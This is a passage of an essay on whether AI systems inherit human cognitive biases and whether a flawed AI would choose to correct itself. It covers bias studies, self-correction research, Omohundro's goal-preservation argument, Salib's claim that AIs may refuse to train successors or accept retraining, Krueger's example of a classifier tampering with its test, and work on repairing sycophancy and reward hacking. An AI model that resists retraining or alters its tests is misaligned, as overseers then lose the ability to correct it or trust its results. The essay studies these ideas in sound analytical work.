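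A model can therefore lose a human bias and still be biased. A model whose answers change with the wording is unreliable whichever way they change. Kraishan warns that a company that checked only for the human framing effect would wrongly conclude that wording made no difference.

### Errors that people do not make

Most of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested were also more likely to answer no than yes, so their advice can depend on how a question is worded. Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you're on an important call. A model may answer no when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and no again when asked whether you should stay on the call.

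Cheung and colleagues found this in a second experiment with 474 people and a third with 491 people, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. 404 Media reports that in the Reddit dilemmas, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two ways of asking, while the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Unlike omission bias, this inconsistency is a flaw on any moral view, because nobody can follow both pieces of advice.

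*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the last experiment looked for the cause of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, a version tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Centaur's results show that tuning on human behaviour doesn't always produce them. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model on what the company and its users considered good behaviour in a chatbot. The chatbot may therefore have learned to prefer inaction more from people's idea of a good adviser than from the decisions people make themselves. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of instruction examples from that of human ratings.

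*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral answers could change when the researchers renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that some earlier claims about the moral preferences of language models don't hold up. Avena and colleagues cite work by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi in which many wrong answers to classic tests came from faulty arithmetic, or from an answer that didn't match the model's own reasoning, rather than from typical human mistakes.

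### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If human biases come from quick intuition, and these steps work like careful thought, reasoning models should be less biased. Kraishan compared them with similar models that answered directly, or with the same models with reasoning switched off. The reasoning models had slightly larger biases, by 0.031 on average, but the margin of error runs from −0.010 to 0.074, so there may be no difference. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases.

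These models did not reason for long, however. Although the limit was 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 and GPT-5.1 used 118. The highest averages for any single question were around 3,400. Kraishan also asked the models to restate every number in the question before answering. Anchoring fell slightly on all five anchoring questions, by an average of 0.015, but five questions are too few to rule out chance.

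Avena and colleagues got a more encouraging result on probability problems. They tested models from eight companies, each with and without reasoning, on 50 textbook exercises and 20 problems that tend to mislead intuition. The models averaged 96% on the exercises and 59% on the misleading problems, even though the misleading problems needed only elementary methods. Reasoning generally helped on the misleading problems, and ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best, at 84%. The study had no human group, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

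The two studies need not conflict. More calculation can solve a probability problem, but it doesn't by itself determine how much a manager should spend or how far to discount an irrelevant number in the question. This also fits Bini and colleagues' finding that larger models became more rational about beliefs but not about preferences.

However, reasoning did not protect models from bad advice. When Avena and colleagues added a wrong answer typical of humans to each misleading problem and presented it as the user's opinion, accuracy fell by 11% relative to the earlier tests. It fell by 7% when they also wrote a faulty justification, but by 34% when they used another model's wrong solution. A mind that checked its work with copies of itself, or with similar models, might be unusually likely to accept their mistakes.

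*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how two OpenAI models answered the trolley problem. When asked whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, GPT-4o said yes in 41.5% of 1,000 answers, and the reasoning model o1-mini did so in 99.2%. When asked whether to push a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never said yes, while o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time. The reasoning model seems to have much less omission bias. But "yes" meant taking action in both dilemmas, so o1-mini may simply have been less inclined to say no.

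### Whether the same wrong answer has the same cause

A machine and a person can make the same mistake for different reasons. People may anchor because they stop adjusting a first guess early to save effort, as Lieder and Griffiths suggest. A language model might anchor because estimates in human writing tend to resemble the numbers that come just before them. If models anchored for the same reason as people, longer reasoning should have reduced anchoring, but in Kraishan's test it didn't. This is weak evidence that the causes differ, partly because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

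The clearest sign of a learned pattern comes from a problem that resembles a famous one but has the opposite answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors. You choose a door. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens one of the other two to show that the car isn't there. The correct answer is to switch to the remaining door, because it hides the car two times out of three.

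Avena and colleagues changed the prize. Behind the three doors are a car, an ordinary sheep, and a sheep whose billionaire owner would pay a great deal to have it back. You want the billionaire's sheep, but the host can't tell the sheep apart. After you choose a door, he opens another that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both remaining doors do, and reveals the ordinary one. Should you switch?

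Suppose you play 600 games and choose each prize 200 times. When you choose the valuable sheep, the host has to show you the ordinary one. When you choose the ordinary sheep, he has to show you the valuable one, so those games don't match what you saw. When you choose the car, he shows you the ordinary sheep about 100 times. That leaves about 300 games that match, and the valuable sheep is behind your own door in 200 of them, so you should stay.

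Several models recommended switching, apparently because they recognised the famous problem and repeated its answer without accounting for what had changed. A person might do the same, but only if they had memorised that answer.

Models can also get questions right from memory. Avena and colleagues found that models did almost perfectly on most well-known paradoxes, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average when the same problems had a different story. Some of the stronger models still recognised the original problems, so the real effect of memory may be larger. Good results on classic tests therefore may not mean that a bias has gone.

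The same problem can make models look more human than they are. Psychology books describe people's wrong answers as well as the right ones, so a model's training data may include the fact that most people take the certain $500. Bini and colleagues used published questions of this kind, so memorization could have skewed their results in either direction. Cheung and colleagues rewrote their dilemmas, which probably makes their results less vulnerable to memorization.

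A wrong answer does the same harm whatever caused it, but the cause affects how to correct it. If the error comes from a shortcut that saves effort, more computing power may help. If it comes from a pattern in the training text, correcting it may require different text. If it comes from human ratings, correcting it may require different raters or a different way of using their judgements.

### Possible minds and the minds people build

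In one version of the argument from flaws, an artificial mind need not inherit human biases. Biases in language models don't refute this, because language models are only one way of building a mind. A critic would have to show that every method passes on human biases, and a simple program that calculates probabilities correctly already avoids one of them, base-rate neglect. But such a program is nowhere near human-level, so the advocate still has to show that some method can produce a mind with human abilities and without human flaws.

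Claims about current AI systems are easier to test. These systems show some human biases, since all seven of Kraishan's models anchored and chatbots showed more omission bias than people. But they don't simply copy us. Larger models answered many questions about beliefs more rationally, and models make some errors that people don't. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may have fewer biases, but we would have to test them to find out.

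In the toy model, a machine could therefore start without some human flaws and still lose much of its capacity to others. No one has worked out whether the new errors language models make are more harmful than the human errors they have lost. The balance could also change with the training method. If developers rely more on problems whose answers a computer can check, models may inherit fewer human mistakes in mathematics and probability. A computer can't check answers to moral dilemmas or questions of preference in this way, so developers would still have to rely on human judgement for those.

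## Whether a flawed mind would choose to correct itself

Today's AI systems have flaws, some human and some not, and the next ones probably will too. Developers can try to remove them, but in one version of the argument from flaws the machine removes them itself, which it will do only if it chooses to.

### Why most paths might end in rationality

*Why will an AGI be rational* argues that a flawed mind would choose to correct itself. It treats every possible mind as a point on a map. A mind that modifies itself moves to another point, and the new mind may then modify itself again. The post predicts that each such path will end at a fixed point, which is a mind that wants no further changes. A mind that sees its own irrationality as a fault will try to correct it, so it is not a fixed point. A rational mind has no such fault to correct, so it can stay where it is. Most paths should therefore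 end in rationality, even if they start far from it.

In the post, a mind is "rational" if its actions are consistent with some purpose. Rationality in this sense differs from intelligence, because a mind can pursue one purpose consistently without being very good at it.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already given a more detailed reason to expect self-correction. A system with goals will try to improve itself, because a better algorithm helps it for as long as it exists. It will also try to stop wasting resources, which circular preferences can cause. Suppose you prefer Chicago to Memphis, New York to Chicago, and Memphis to New York. If you start in Memphis and pay $10 for each move to a city you prefer, after three moves you are back in Memphis and $30 poorer.

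Omohundro appeals to the expected utility theorem from economics. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. On his account, an agent must act as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function, using probabilities that it updates correctly on new evidence. Otherwise, in some situations it will lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards.

People have irrationalities like this too. In an earlier talk, Omohundro (2007) explains that evolution fixes only the bugs that something is currently exploiting, so people behave sensibly in situations their ancestors often met but can be very irrational in new ones. A self-improving AI could look ahead and repair weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet, though he adds in the later talk that the repair must not take too many resources.

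### From exploitable to motivated

The theorem describes what can happen to an inconsistent agent, but not whether the agent will do anything about it. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore split Omohundro's thesis into two claims. They accept the weak claim, that an AI of a generic design could develop a drive towards rationality. They think the strong claim, that it very likely would, requires several more assumptions.

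One assumption is that the losses from inconsistency are large enough to matter. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but they rarely lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. An AI that was equally good at protecting itself would have little to gain from perfect consistency. A perfectly rational agent would find even those small losses intolerable, but the AI deciding whether to change itself isn't perfectly rational yet. The pressure to correct itself would be stronger in a market full of other AIs looking for weaknesses to exploit.

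Rationality may also have a drawback, because an agent that maximises a utility function will sacrifice anything the function leaves out for the smallest gain in what it includes. If a mind with a jumble of half-understood values tried to write them as one function, it might leave one out and lose it permanently. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that such a mind could decide that becoming rational was too dangerous, especially if it didn't understand itself well.

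They also use humans as a test case. Many people make no effort to become more rational, and some avoid it on principle, like the Puritan John Cotton, who thought that learning and wit made a person more useful to Satan. Others give up some of their mental ability for pleasure. A commenter objects that this last group is no counterexample, because rationality is useful mainly as a means to other things, so trading a little of it for pleasure is like spending earned money on a holiday. That seems right, but it also weakens the prediction, because if a rational agent can have good reasons to give up some rationality, a flawed agent can have good reasons not to acquire more.

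In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro's general argument for such drives intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. Nobody has yet observed which of its biases a self-modifying mind chooses to remove.

### An impatient mind

The fixed-point post has one concrete example of a flaw that a mind would want to correct, which is hyperbolic discounting. Discounting means valuing a reward less the longer you have to wait for it. Under a simple hyperbolic rule,

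value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Suppose an agent that follows this rule must choose between a reward of 100 units on day 10 and one of 110 units on day 11. Its preference changes as the rewards get closer.

| Day on which it considers the choice | Value of 100 on day 10 | Value of 110 on day 11 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.09 | 9.17 | 110 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 2 | 11.11 | 11 | 100 |
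| 5 | 16.67 | 15.71 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 55 | 100 |

On day 0 the agent wants to wait for the 110, but it can predict that on day 10 it will take the 100. It therefore has a reason to rewrite its discounting rule or make it impossible to take the smaller reward. This supports the post's claim that some flaws make a mind want to change.

However, the wish to change may be very weak. On day 0 the two rewards differ in value by less than 0.08 units, so the agent would give up at most 0.08 units that day to bind itself. By day 10 it would give up as much as 45 units to get free, because it now values the 110 at only 55. The agent therefore needs a lock that it can set up by giving up very little, but that its later self can't break even by giving up far more. Rewriting its discounting rule might work, because that would also remove the later wish to break the lock.

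The agent also need not become an exponential discounter, the kind economists usually call rational. An exponential discounter multiplies a reward's value by the same fraction for every day of delay. If it prefers 110 on day 11 to 100 on day 10, it also prefers 110 tomorrow to 100 today, because the extra wait is one day either way. On day 0, our agent prefers the 110 when the rewards are 10 and 11 days away, but it prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow, which it values at only 55. No exponential rule can reproduce both preferences, so the agent would have to give up at least one of them to become an exponential discounter.

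A successor that always measures delay from day 0 would preserve the original agent's wishes. It values a unit on day 10 at 1/11 and a unit on day 11 at 1/12, whenever it makes the choice, so it never changes its mind about the 110. It also becomes more patient, as the post predicts. On day 100 it would give up 100 units for anything over about 101 units the next day, whereas the original agent would want more than 200. But it is patient only because day 100 is far from day 0, which is an odd reason.

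The outcome also depends on when the agent becomes able to modify itself. Suppose it has an identical twin that can't do so until day 5. By then the twin prefers the 100, so it will commit itself to taking the 100. Both agents are then perfectly consistent, but they make opposite choices. Consistency can therefore remove the conflict between a mind's earlier and later preferences without settling which it should follow.

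A more extreme case is an agent that cares only about the next hour. If it built a successor to serve its present goals, the successor would be stable but useless, because it would care about that particular hour forever, even after it was over.

### Where the journeys end

The exceptions, according to the post, are minds that want to keep their irrationalities. Such minds may be rare, as the post claims, but some ordinary human flaws have nearly the same effect. People tend to believe that they are less biased than others, and a mind with that bias would see little reason to correct itself. It would then keep its other flaws too, without ever deciding to.

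Even if self-protecting flaws are rare, many minds could still end up with them, because some fixed points may attract more minds than others. Imagine 1,000 possible starting minds and ten fixed points, nine rational and one irrational. If 600 of the minds reach the irrational one and 400 reach the other nine, then 90% of the fixed points are rational but 60% of the minds end up irrational. A fixed point that attracts many possible minds may still not matter if nobody builds those minds. If developers only ever start from 50 of the 1,000, only the outcomes for those 50 matter.

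The post partly recognises this, saying that the result depends on which zone a mind starts in and that most minds will become rational if there is nothing particular about the starting point. But the minds people build do have particular starting points, because developers choose the training text, reward the answers they like, and may restrict what a system can change about itself. The post also says that someone could probably create an AI that stays irrational by starting from a carefully selected system.

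Some self-modifying minds may never reach a fixed point. Suppose a cautious mind decides that it misses too many opportunities and makes itself bolder. The bolder mind then decides that it takes too many risks and makes itself cautious again. The post treats such a cycle as a single agent, which makes the cycle a fixed point by definition. But an agent that keeps undoing its own changes does not obviously serve any one purpose.

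The definition of rationality is also a problem here. A commenter points out that if serving a single purpose makes an agent rational, then a machine that only makes paper clips is more rational than one that also tries to keep people alive. The author answers that he is still confused about these topics. Any behaviour, including an endless cycle, maximises some sufficiently complicated utility function. So the prediction is informative only if the purposes are fairly simple, and it's unclear why self-modification should favour simple purposes.

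### The convergent rationality thesis

The AI researcher David Krueger named the more general idea the convergent rationality thesis. It holds that as minds become more intelligent through experience and reflection, they also tend to become more rational, meaning they plan ahead and choose whatever best serves their goals, even if they didn't start out that way.

Krueger gives the example of a program that learns to sort pictures into categories and is scored on the share it gets right. Some pictures are ambiguous, so it can't reach 100% by sorting better, but it could by tampering with the test so that every picture came from the same category. A ruthless planner would do this, but in Krueger's experience ordinary learning programs don't, even when they can. The strong version predicts that they would start to, given enough capacity and training pressure.

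Krueger suspects that there are limits self-improvement won't cross. He compares them to infinity, which you can't reach by counting no matter how many times you add one. His main reason is that rationality looks like a design choice, because engineers can build a system that ignores the distant future or can't revise a mistaken model of the world.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the thesis as the claim that AI systems must become more rational, or more like agents, as they become more capable. Krueger thought "must" was too strong. He would say instead that unlimited growth in capability drives unlimited growth in rationality, and he thought the thesis was still too imprecise for anyone to simply agree or disagree with it.

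They also differ over what would cause the change. Shah takes "rational" to mean goal-directed, and he thinks AI systems will probably become goal-directed because people have goals and will build systems to achieve them. A route planner such as Google Maps has no need to develop goals of its own. Krueger agrees that people's incentives matter, and considers them the larger source of danger, but his thesis is about a pressure within the machine that would exist whatever its builders intended. A self-correcting AI would need that kind of pressure. If Shah is right, AI systems may well become fairly rational, but because people replace them with better ones rather than because they correct themselves.

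### Agents that replace part of themselves

Defenders of the thesis give examples of agents that would correct themselves unprompted. One involves causal decision theory, the rule that you should choose the action with the best effects. Suppose a very reliable forecaster offers you two boxes. The open one contains $1,000, and the closed one contains $1,000,000 if the forecaster expected you to take only that box, or nothing if it expected you to take both. The forecaster has already acted, so whatever is in the closed box, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. An agent that follows the causal rule therefore takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000.

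But suppose the agent hears about this the day before the forecast. Changing its decision procedure will then have an effect, because the forecaster will expect its new self to take one box and will fill that box. So the agent should replace its rule, by that rule's own standard. Some philosophers think the causal rule is perfectly rational, so it's debatable whether the agent has corrected a flaw. Either way, the rule is unstable in an agent that can rewrite itself.

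The replacement is incomplete, though. If the forecaster acted before the rewrite, changing the decision procedure can no longer affect what is in the closed box, so the agent has no reason to build a successor that would take one box in those cases. As with the impatient agent, the successor's behavior permanently depends on when the agent first edited itself. Krueger cites this difficulty as a sign that an agent may be unable to reach some kinds of rationality unless it starts with them.

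Another example is an agent that is rational in every way except that its programmers made it certain that 51 (3 × 17) is prime. No evidence can change its mind. But when it designs a successor, it sees no need to build that belief in, since it expects any competent mind to work out for itself which numbers are prime. The successor does the arithmetic and finds that 51 is not prime, so the flaw disappears even though the original agent never noticed it.

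This works only if the agent designs its successor from scratch. If it copies itself and edits the copy, the copy will have the same false belief. And if the agent tests its successor on arithmetic, it will mark the correct answer wrong and may change the successor to give the wrong one.

The defender who offers these examples admits that the agents in them are almost completely rational, with one small fault added on purpose. The agents can use their otherwise sound reasoning to deal with that fault. In a human, or a machine trained on human text, the flaws may affect the reasoning that decides what to change. The examples suggest that a nearly rational mind would tend to become more rational, but they are much weaker evidence about a mind like ours.

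### Whether a quirk is a flaw or a value

A mind that corrects its mistakes will not necessarily correct its goals. Omohundro argues that a rational system will usually protect its goals, because it uses them to judge every proposed change, including a change to the goals themselves. He compares this to a person deciding whether to try crack. They might be blissfully happy as an addict, but they refuse because they judge that life by what they care about now.

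Whether a mind removes a quirk depends on whether it sees the quirk as a mistake about how to get what it wants or as part of what it wants. Suppose a machine refuses a bet with an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. If it refuses because it has miscalculated the odds, it will want the error pointed out. If it refuses because it cares more about losses than gains, showing it that the bet gains $5 on average won't change its decision, and it may resist attempts to edit that preference. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell which reason the machine has.

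In hyperbolic discounting, the agent's change of mind between day 0 and day 10 is a flaw by its own standards, because it leads to a result that the agent wants to prevent on day 0. Its impatience on day 0, however, may simply be what it values. The agent can therefore bind itself against the later change of mind and still prefer 100 today to 110 tomorrow.

The omission bias of chatbots raises the same problem. A machine that judged actions only by their results would choose to remove the bias, but one that considered causing harm worse than allowing it would choose to keep the bias. People who expect AI to shed human irrationality sometimes mean traits like this, which self-correction may reliably preserve.

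There are exceptions in which an agent would change its own goals. Omohundro lists three:

- Its goals refer to themselves. If it wants the utility function stored inside it to have the value zero for as long as possible, it should rewrite that function.
- Its goals take up so much storage that it pays to delete the parts it never expects to use.
- A new goal would deter an enemy. An agent that sincerely wants revenge, even at great cost to itself, may be safer if others know it.

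Omohundro thinks the first two are unlikely to matter much. The third has a counterpart in which the agent removes a goal. Suppose a paper-clip machine also has a horror of seeing a certain meaningless string of characters in print. Nobody would print the string by accident, but someone who knew about the horror could use it for blackmail. The machine may decide that it's safer to give up this value, even though nobody has shown that the value was a mistake.

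### More rational or more intelligent

A mind that wanted to become fully rational, and succeeded, would pursue its goals consistently and update its beliefs correctly, but it might still have a poor memory, little computing power and no talent for physics. The smaller machine in the toy model, which has a capacity of 80 and no flaws, could be like this. To become more intelligent, such a mind would need more capacity or better methods, and it might have good reasons to refuse them.

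The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, explains why an AI might choose not to improve itself. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to make them by bending wire. It may come to value bending wire for its own sake, much as people value food and sex for their own sake and not as ways to spread their genes. If it trained a more capable successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting paper clips in moulds is quicker, and come to value casting. The developers would consider this progress, but the first AI would consider it a disaster, because a more powerful machine would be using up the metal for something the first AI doesn't care about.

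Salib argues that AIs would find it roughly as hard to pass their goals on to a more capable successor as people find it to give their goals to AI. Copying the official reward isn't enough, because the AI's real goals may differ from it and are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read. He thinks an AI will probably be able to recognise this danger before it can improve itself, and to improve itself before it can solve the problem. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly the human level, at least if the AIs get their way.

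Chalmers lists this disinclination among his defeaters, and it would affect careful minds the most. A reckless AI might improve itself without thinking about what its successor would want, while an AI that had already become more rational would be more likely to foresee the problem and stop. This prediction is uncertain because it assumes that AIs will have fairly definite goals and care strongly about what happens to those goals. An AI without such goals might not object to a successor with different ones. Developers may also train a more capable system regardless of what the current one prefers, and Salib accepts that people could build dangerous superintelligent machines without help from AI.

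Correcting one bias may be much less risky to a mind's goals than training a new mind, so an AI could reasonably agree to the correction but refuse the training. If a faithful copy of a human brain made that choice, and all its flaws were removable, it would rise from 80 to 100 in the toy model and choose to stay there, still behind the best humans.

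## Finding, changing and checking a flaw from the inside

A mind that wants to remove a bias has to find it, change whatever causes it, and check that the change has helped. All seven language models in Kraishan's test showed anchoring, in which estimates shift towards irrelevant numbers. A similar machine trying to fix this in itself could fail at any of the three steps, and it would have to carry them all out with the same mind that has the flaw.

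### Noticing the flaw

The machine can't detect the bias from a single estimate. If it reads "80,000" in an unrelated sentence and then estimates that a project will cost $56,000, nothing in that figure shows that the estimate would otherwise have been $50,000. People have the same difficulty, and they also tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot.

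West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, found that none of the blind spots they measured was smaller in people with more cognitive ability or more careful habits of thought. If anything, the more able people had larger ones. People without a blind spot were also no better at avoiding the classic biases. So we can't assume that a mind will start to notice its faults as it becomes more capable, though the gap in ability between a person and a future machine might be much larger than the gaps between people.

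A machine has one advantage in detecting anchoring. A person who has seen a number can't unsee it, but a program can run two fresh copies of itself, show the number to only one, and compare their estimates. With enough repetitions, it could measure its own anchoring quite precisely without introspection. But it has to suspect anchoring first. The method also detects only inconsistencies, so it would miss a mistake that both copies make, such as a false belief about the typical cost of a project.

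### Whether language models catch their own mistakes

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it doesn't know any better, or because it knows better but doesn't use the knowledge. To tell these apart, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same mistake in two forms. In one, the user asks for 1 + 1 and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and "The answer is 3" appears as the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The score is

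blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's) / (accuracy when the mistake is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's mistake but only 20% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%.

The tests had 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors that another model had inserted, and 448 problems with errors that language models had actually made. Across 14 openly available models that don't reason before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

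These figures describe mistakes that Tsui inserted into the models' own output. In a further test, Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so they had the knowledge to correct at least that share. They may have been unable to recognise the rest no matter who had made them, in which case better checking habits would not help.

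Tsui reduced the blind spot for inserted mistakes by 89.3% on average by adding the word "Wait" after the mistake. In models trained to reason at length, the blind spot was already small and sometimes negative, meaning that they corrected their own mistakes slightly more often than the user's. Tsui blames the training data. People prefer polished answers, so the median example in several ordinary training sets contains no words such as "wait" or "hmm" that mark a correction. The median example in one set written by a reasoning model contains 170. However, every reply in Tsui's tests contained a mistake, so the scores don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

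### Checking an answer and producing one

A mind can make a mistake and still be able to spot it, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Someone who fails to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 can still confirm that 83 × 97 works.

This helps only if the checking is good enough, and Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, cite recent findings that language models detect a limited share of the errors in their written reasoning. Imagine a mind that gets 70% of its answers right. It checks each answer and tries again until one passes. If its attempts are independent of each other, its final accuracy depends on how often it rejects wrong and right answers:

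| Wrong answers it rejects | Right answers it rejects | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 10% | 81% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% |
| 10% | 20% | 67% |

Checking its own answers makes a mind more accurate only if it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, and less accurate if it does the reverse.

Biases are a particularly hard case because a machine's repeated attempts are not independent. A machine that has anchored on 80,000 will probably do so again on its second try, and it will judge both estimates by a standard that has shifted in the same direction. Tsui suggests passing a model's output to other models, so that any mistake they check is not their own. That may help, but Avena and colleagues found that models were unusually likely to accept another model's wrong solution.

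### Changing something you don't understand

Suppose the machine has measured its anchoring and now wants to remove it. According to *Why will an AGI be rational*, this only requires rewriting some code. For some programs that is true. A program might contain the line

estimate = 0.8 × own calculation + 0.2 × last number read

which turns a calculation of 50,000 into an estimate of 56,000 if the last number was 80,000. Anyone who can read the program can delete the second term and change 0.8 to 1, and the bias is gone.

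A neural network has no such line. The last number affects the estimate through many weights acting together, and the same weights help with other tasks. If the machine weakened every weight that lets a nearby number influence an estimate, it would anchor less, but it would also ignore numbers it needed. A sales forecast, for example, should depend on last year's sales, even if that was the last number the machine read. To remove the bias without this loss, the machine has to become better at telling which numbers matter. So it can have access to its own weights without knowing how to repair itself, just as a woman could have a complete map of her nerve cells without knowing how to stop being afraid of flying.

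Sotala reports that Richard Loosemore doubts, more generally, that anyone can derive the global behaviour of a mind from its local parts. In traffic, for example, one driver who brakes too hard can start a jam that travels backwards along the motorway even though every car in it is going forwards, and you would not learn this by taking a car apart. If minds are like traffic, a machine might be unable to predict what a small change to its weights would do without making the change and observing the result.

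Developers already change models they don't fully understand. The simplest way is prompting, which means giving the model extra instructions. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so any flaw it corrects returns when the instructions are removed. It greatly reduced the self-correction blind spot, but did little to reduce anchoring in Kraishan's test.

Retraining changes the weights themselves, by adjusting them to fit new examples. Tsui retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot fell on all three sets of problems:

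| Problems | Blind spot before | Blind spot after |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 83% | 9% |
| School mathematics | 97% | 35% |
| Real errors by language models | 89% | 21% |

More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, but the habit of correcting mistakes carried over to mathematical problems. The repair required only suitable examples, so nobody had to know which weights were responsible.

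A more direct method is steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Tsui calculated the average difference between these numbers when a mistake was the model's own and when it was the user's, then subtracted that difference while the model processed its own mistake. The model corrected itself more often. This suggests that a single adjustment can sometimes control a general habit, even in a network where no single weight does. But adding "Wait" caused almost none of this internal change, so Tsui found only one of at least two mechanisms.

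Steering too strongly can also harm a model's performance. At the highest strength, Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions fell from 49% to 27%, and it sometimes began a new reply to its own text, as if the user had written it.

### What ten repairs did to other abilities

Retraining has side effects too, and the broadest measurements come from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The researchers set AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten failures in small open models with between 2 and 7 billion weights. These failures included sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty. The agents devised retraining methods, and the best method for each failure substantially reduced it.

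Chen and colleagues also gave each repaired model three tests of general ability. Scores for general knowledge stayed level or rose after eight of the ten repairs. Scores for school mathematics stayed level or rose after seven, but fell by 10 points after the repair of reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Scores for following precise instructions, such as writing a certain number of words, fell after all ten repairs, and by between 9.5 and 12 points after five of them.

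The experiment's rules allowed these repairs because each fall in score, taken alone, could have been chance. With only 200 test questions, the rules rejected a method only if its score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. But chance does not convincingly explain ten falls out of ten. If the results were independent and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times. The results are not independent, though, because they share the same questions and some share a model.

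This is direct evidence about premise 4 of the argument from flaws, that nothing else about the mind gets worse. Each of these repairs probably made something else slightly worse. A series of them might remove every known fault but leave the model noticeably worse at doing what people asked.

### Waiting for a proof

A cautious machine could refuse to change itself until it had proved that the change was an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a design that works this way. It starts with an ordinary program for solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, the statements it may assume in a proof. They describe its hardware, its original code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility function. The machine then does the following:

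1. It generates possible rewrites of its own code, together with attempts to prove that they are useful.
2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now will lead to higher utility than leaving the code alone.
3. When it finds one, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the machine, including the program that searches for proofs.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it can still make a better rewrite later. Suppose one rewrite would gain 10 units, but by searching a little longer, the machine would lose 1 unit and find another rewrite that gains 12. Leaving the code alone for now is then worth 11, so the machine can't prove that it should make the first rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and its original way of searching.

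To prove that it should stop anchoring, a Gödel machine would need axioms about how often it will meet irrelevant numbers. If those axioms were wrong, it could prove that a harmful change was beneficial. If the agent that was certain 51 is prime were a Gödel machine, that belief would contradict its other axioms about arithmetic. In standard logic, a contradiction allows a proof of anything, so the agent could prove that any rewrite was an improvement.

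Even with sound axioms, a Gödel machine must pass over some real improvements because it cannot prove that they are useful. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided that a program can list its axioms. A machine with limited time and memory must also pass over improvements whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either." But people often improve things without a proof, by trying a change and seeing whether it works.

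### The Löbian obstacle

Proof also causes trouble when a machine tries to build a successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes the problem. "Tiling" means that each agent would build another much like itself, as one floor tile follows another.

Suppose a parent agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, meaning that it will either achieve the parent's goal or change nothing important. Building a child agent is an action, so the parent must first prove that building it is safe. The child will follow the same rule with the same axioms, so the parent can prove that the child will do only what the child has proved to be safe. To prove that those actions will actually be safe, the parent would also have to prove that whatever the child proves is true. Because they share the same axioms, the parent would have to prove that its own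 proofs can be trusted.

A theorem by the mathematician Martin Löb rules this out. Call the system of axioms T, and let X be any statement, even a false one such as "1 = 2". Suppose T could prove "if T proves X, then X is true". Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then X is true". The following reasoning is possible within T:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T has proved "if T proves L, then X is true", because that is L.
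2. T can also prove that it has proved L, by checking the proof. Putting the two together, it proves X.
3. By our assumption, if T proves X, then X is true. So X is true.
4. These steps show that if T proves L, then X is true. But that is L itself, so T has now proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, X is true by step 4.

T has now proved that 1 = 2. A system that trusted all its own proofs in advance could prove anything, so a consistent one can extend this trust only to statements it can already prove. The parent could still check each of the child's actions individually, but a more intelligent child would be of little use if the parent had to work out its every action first. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares therefore look for ways to reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than the current one.

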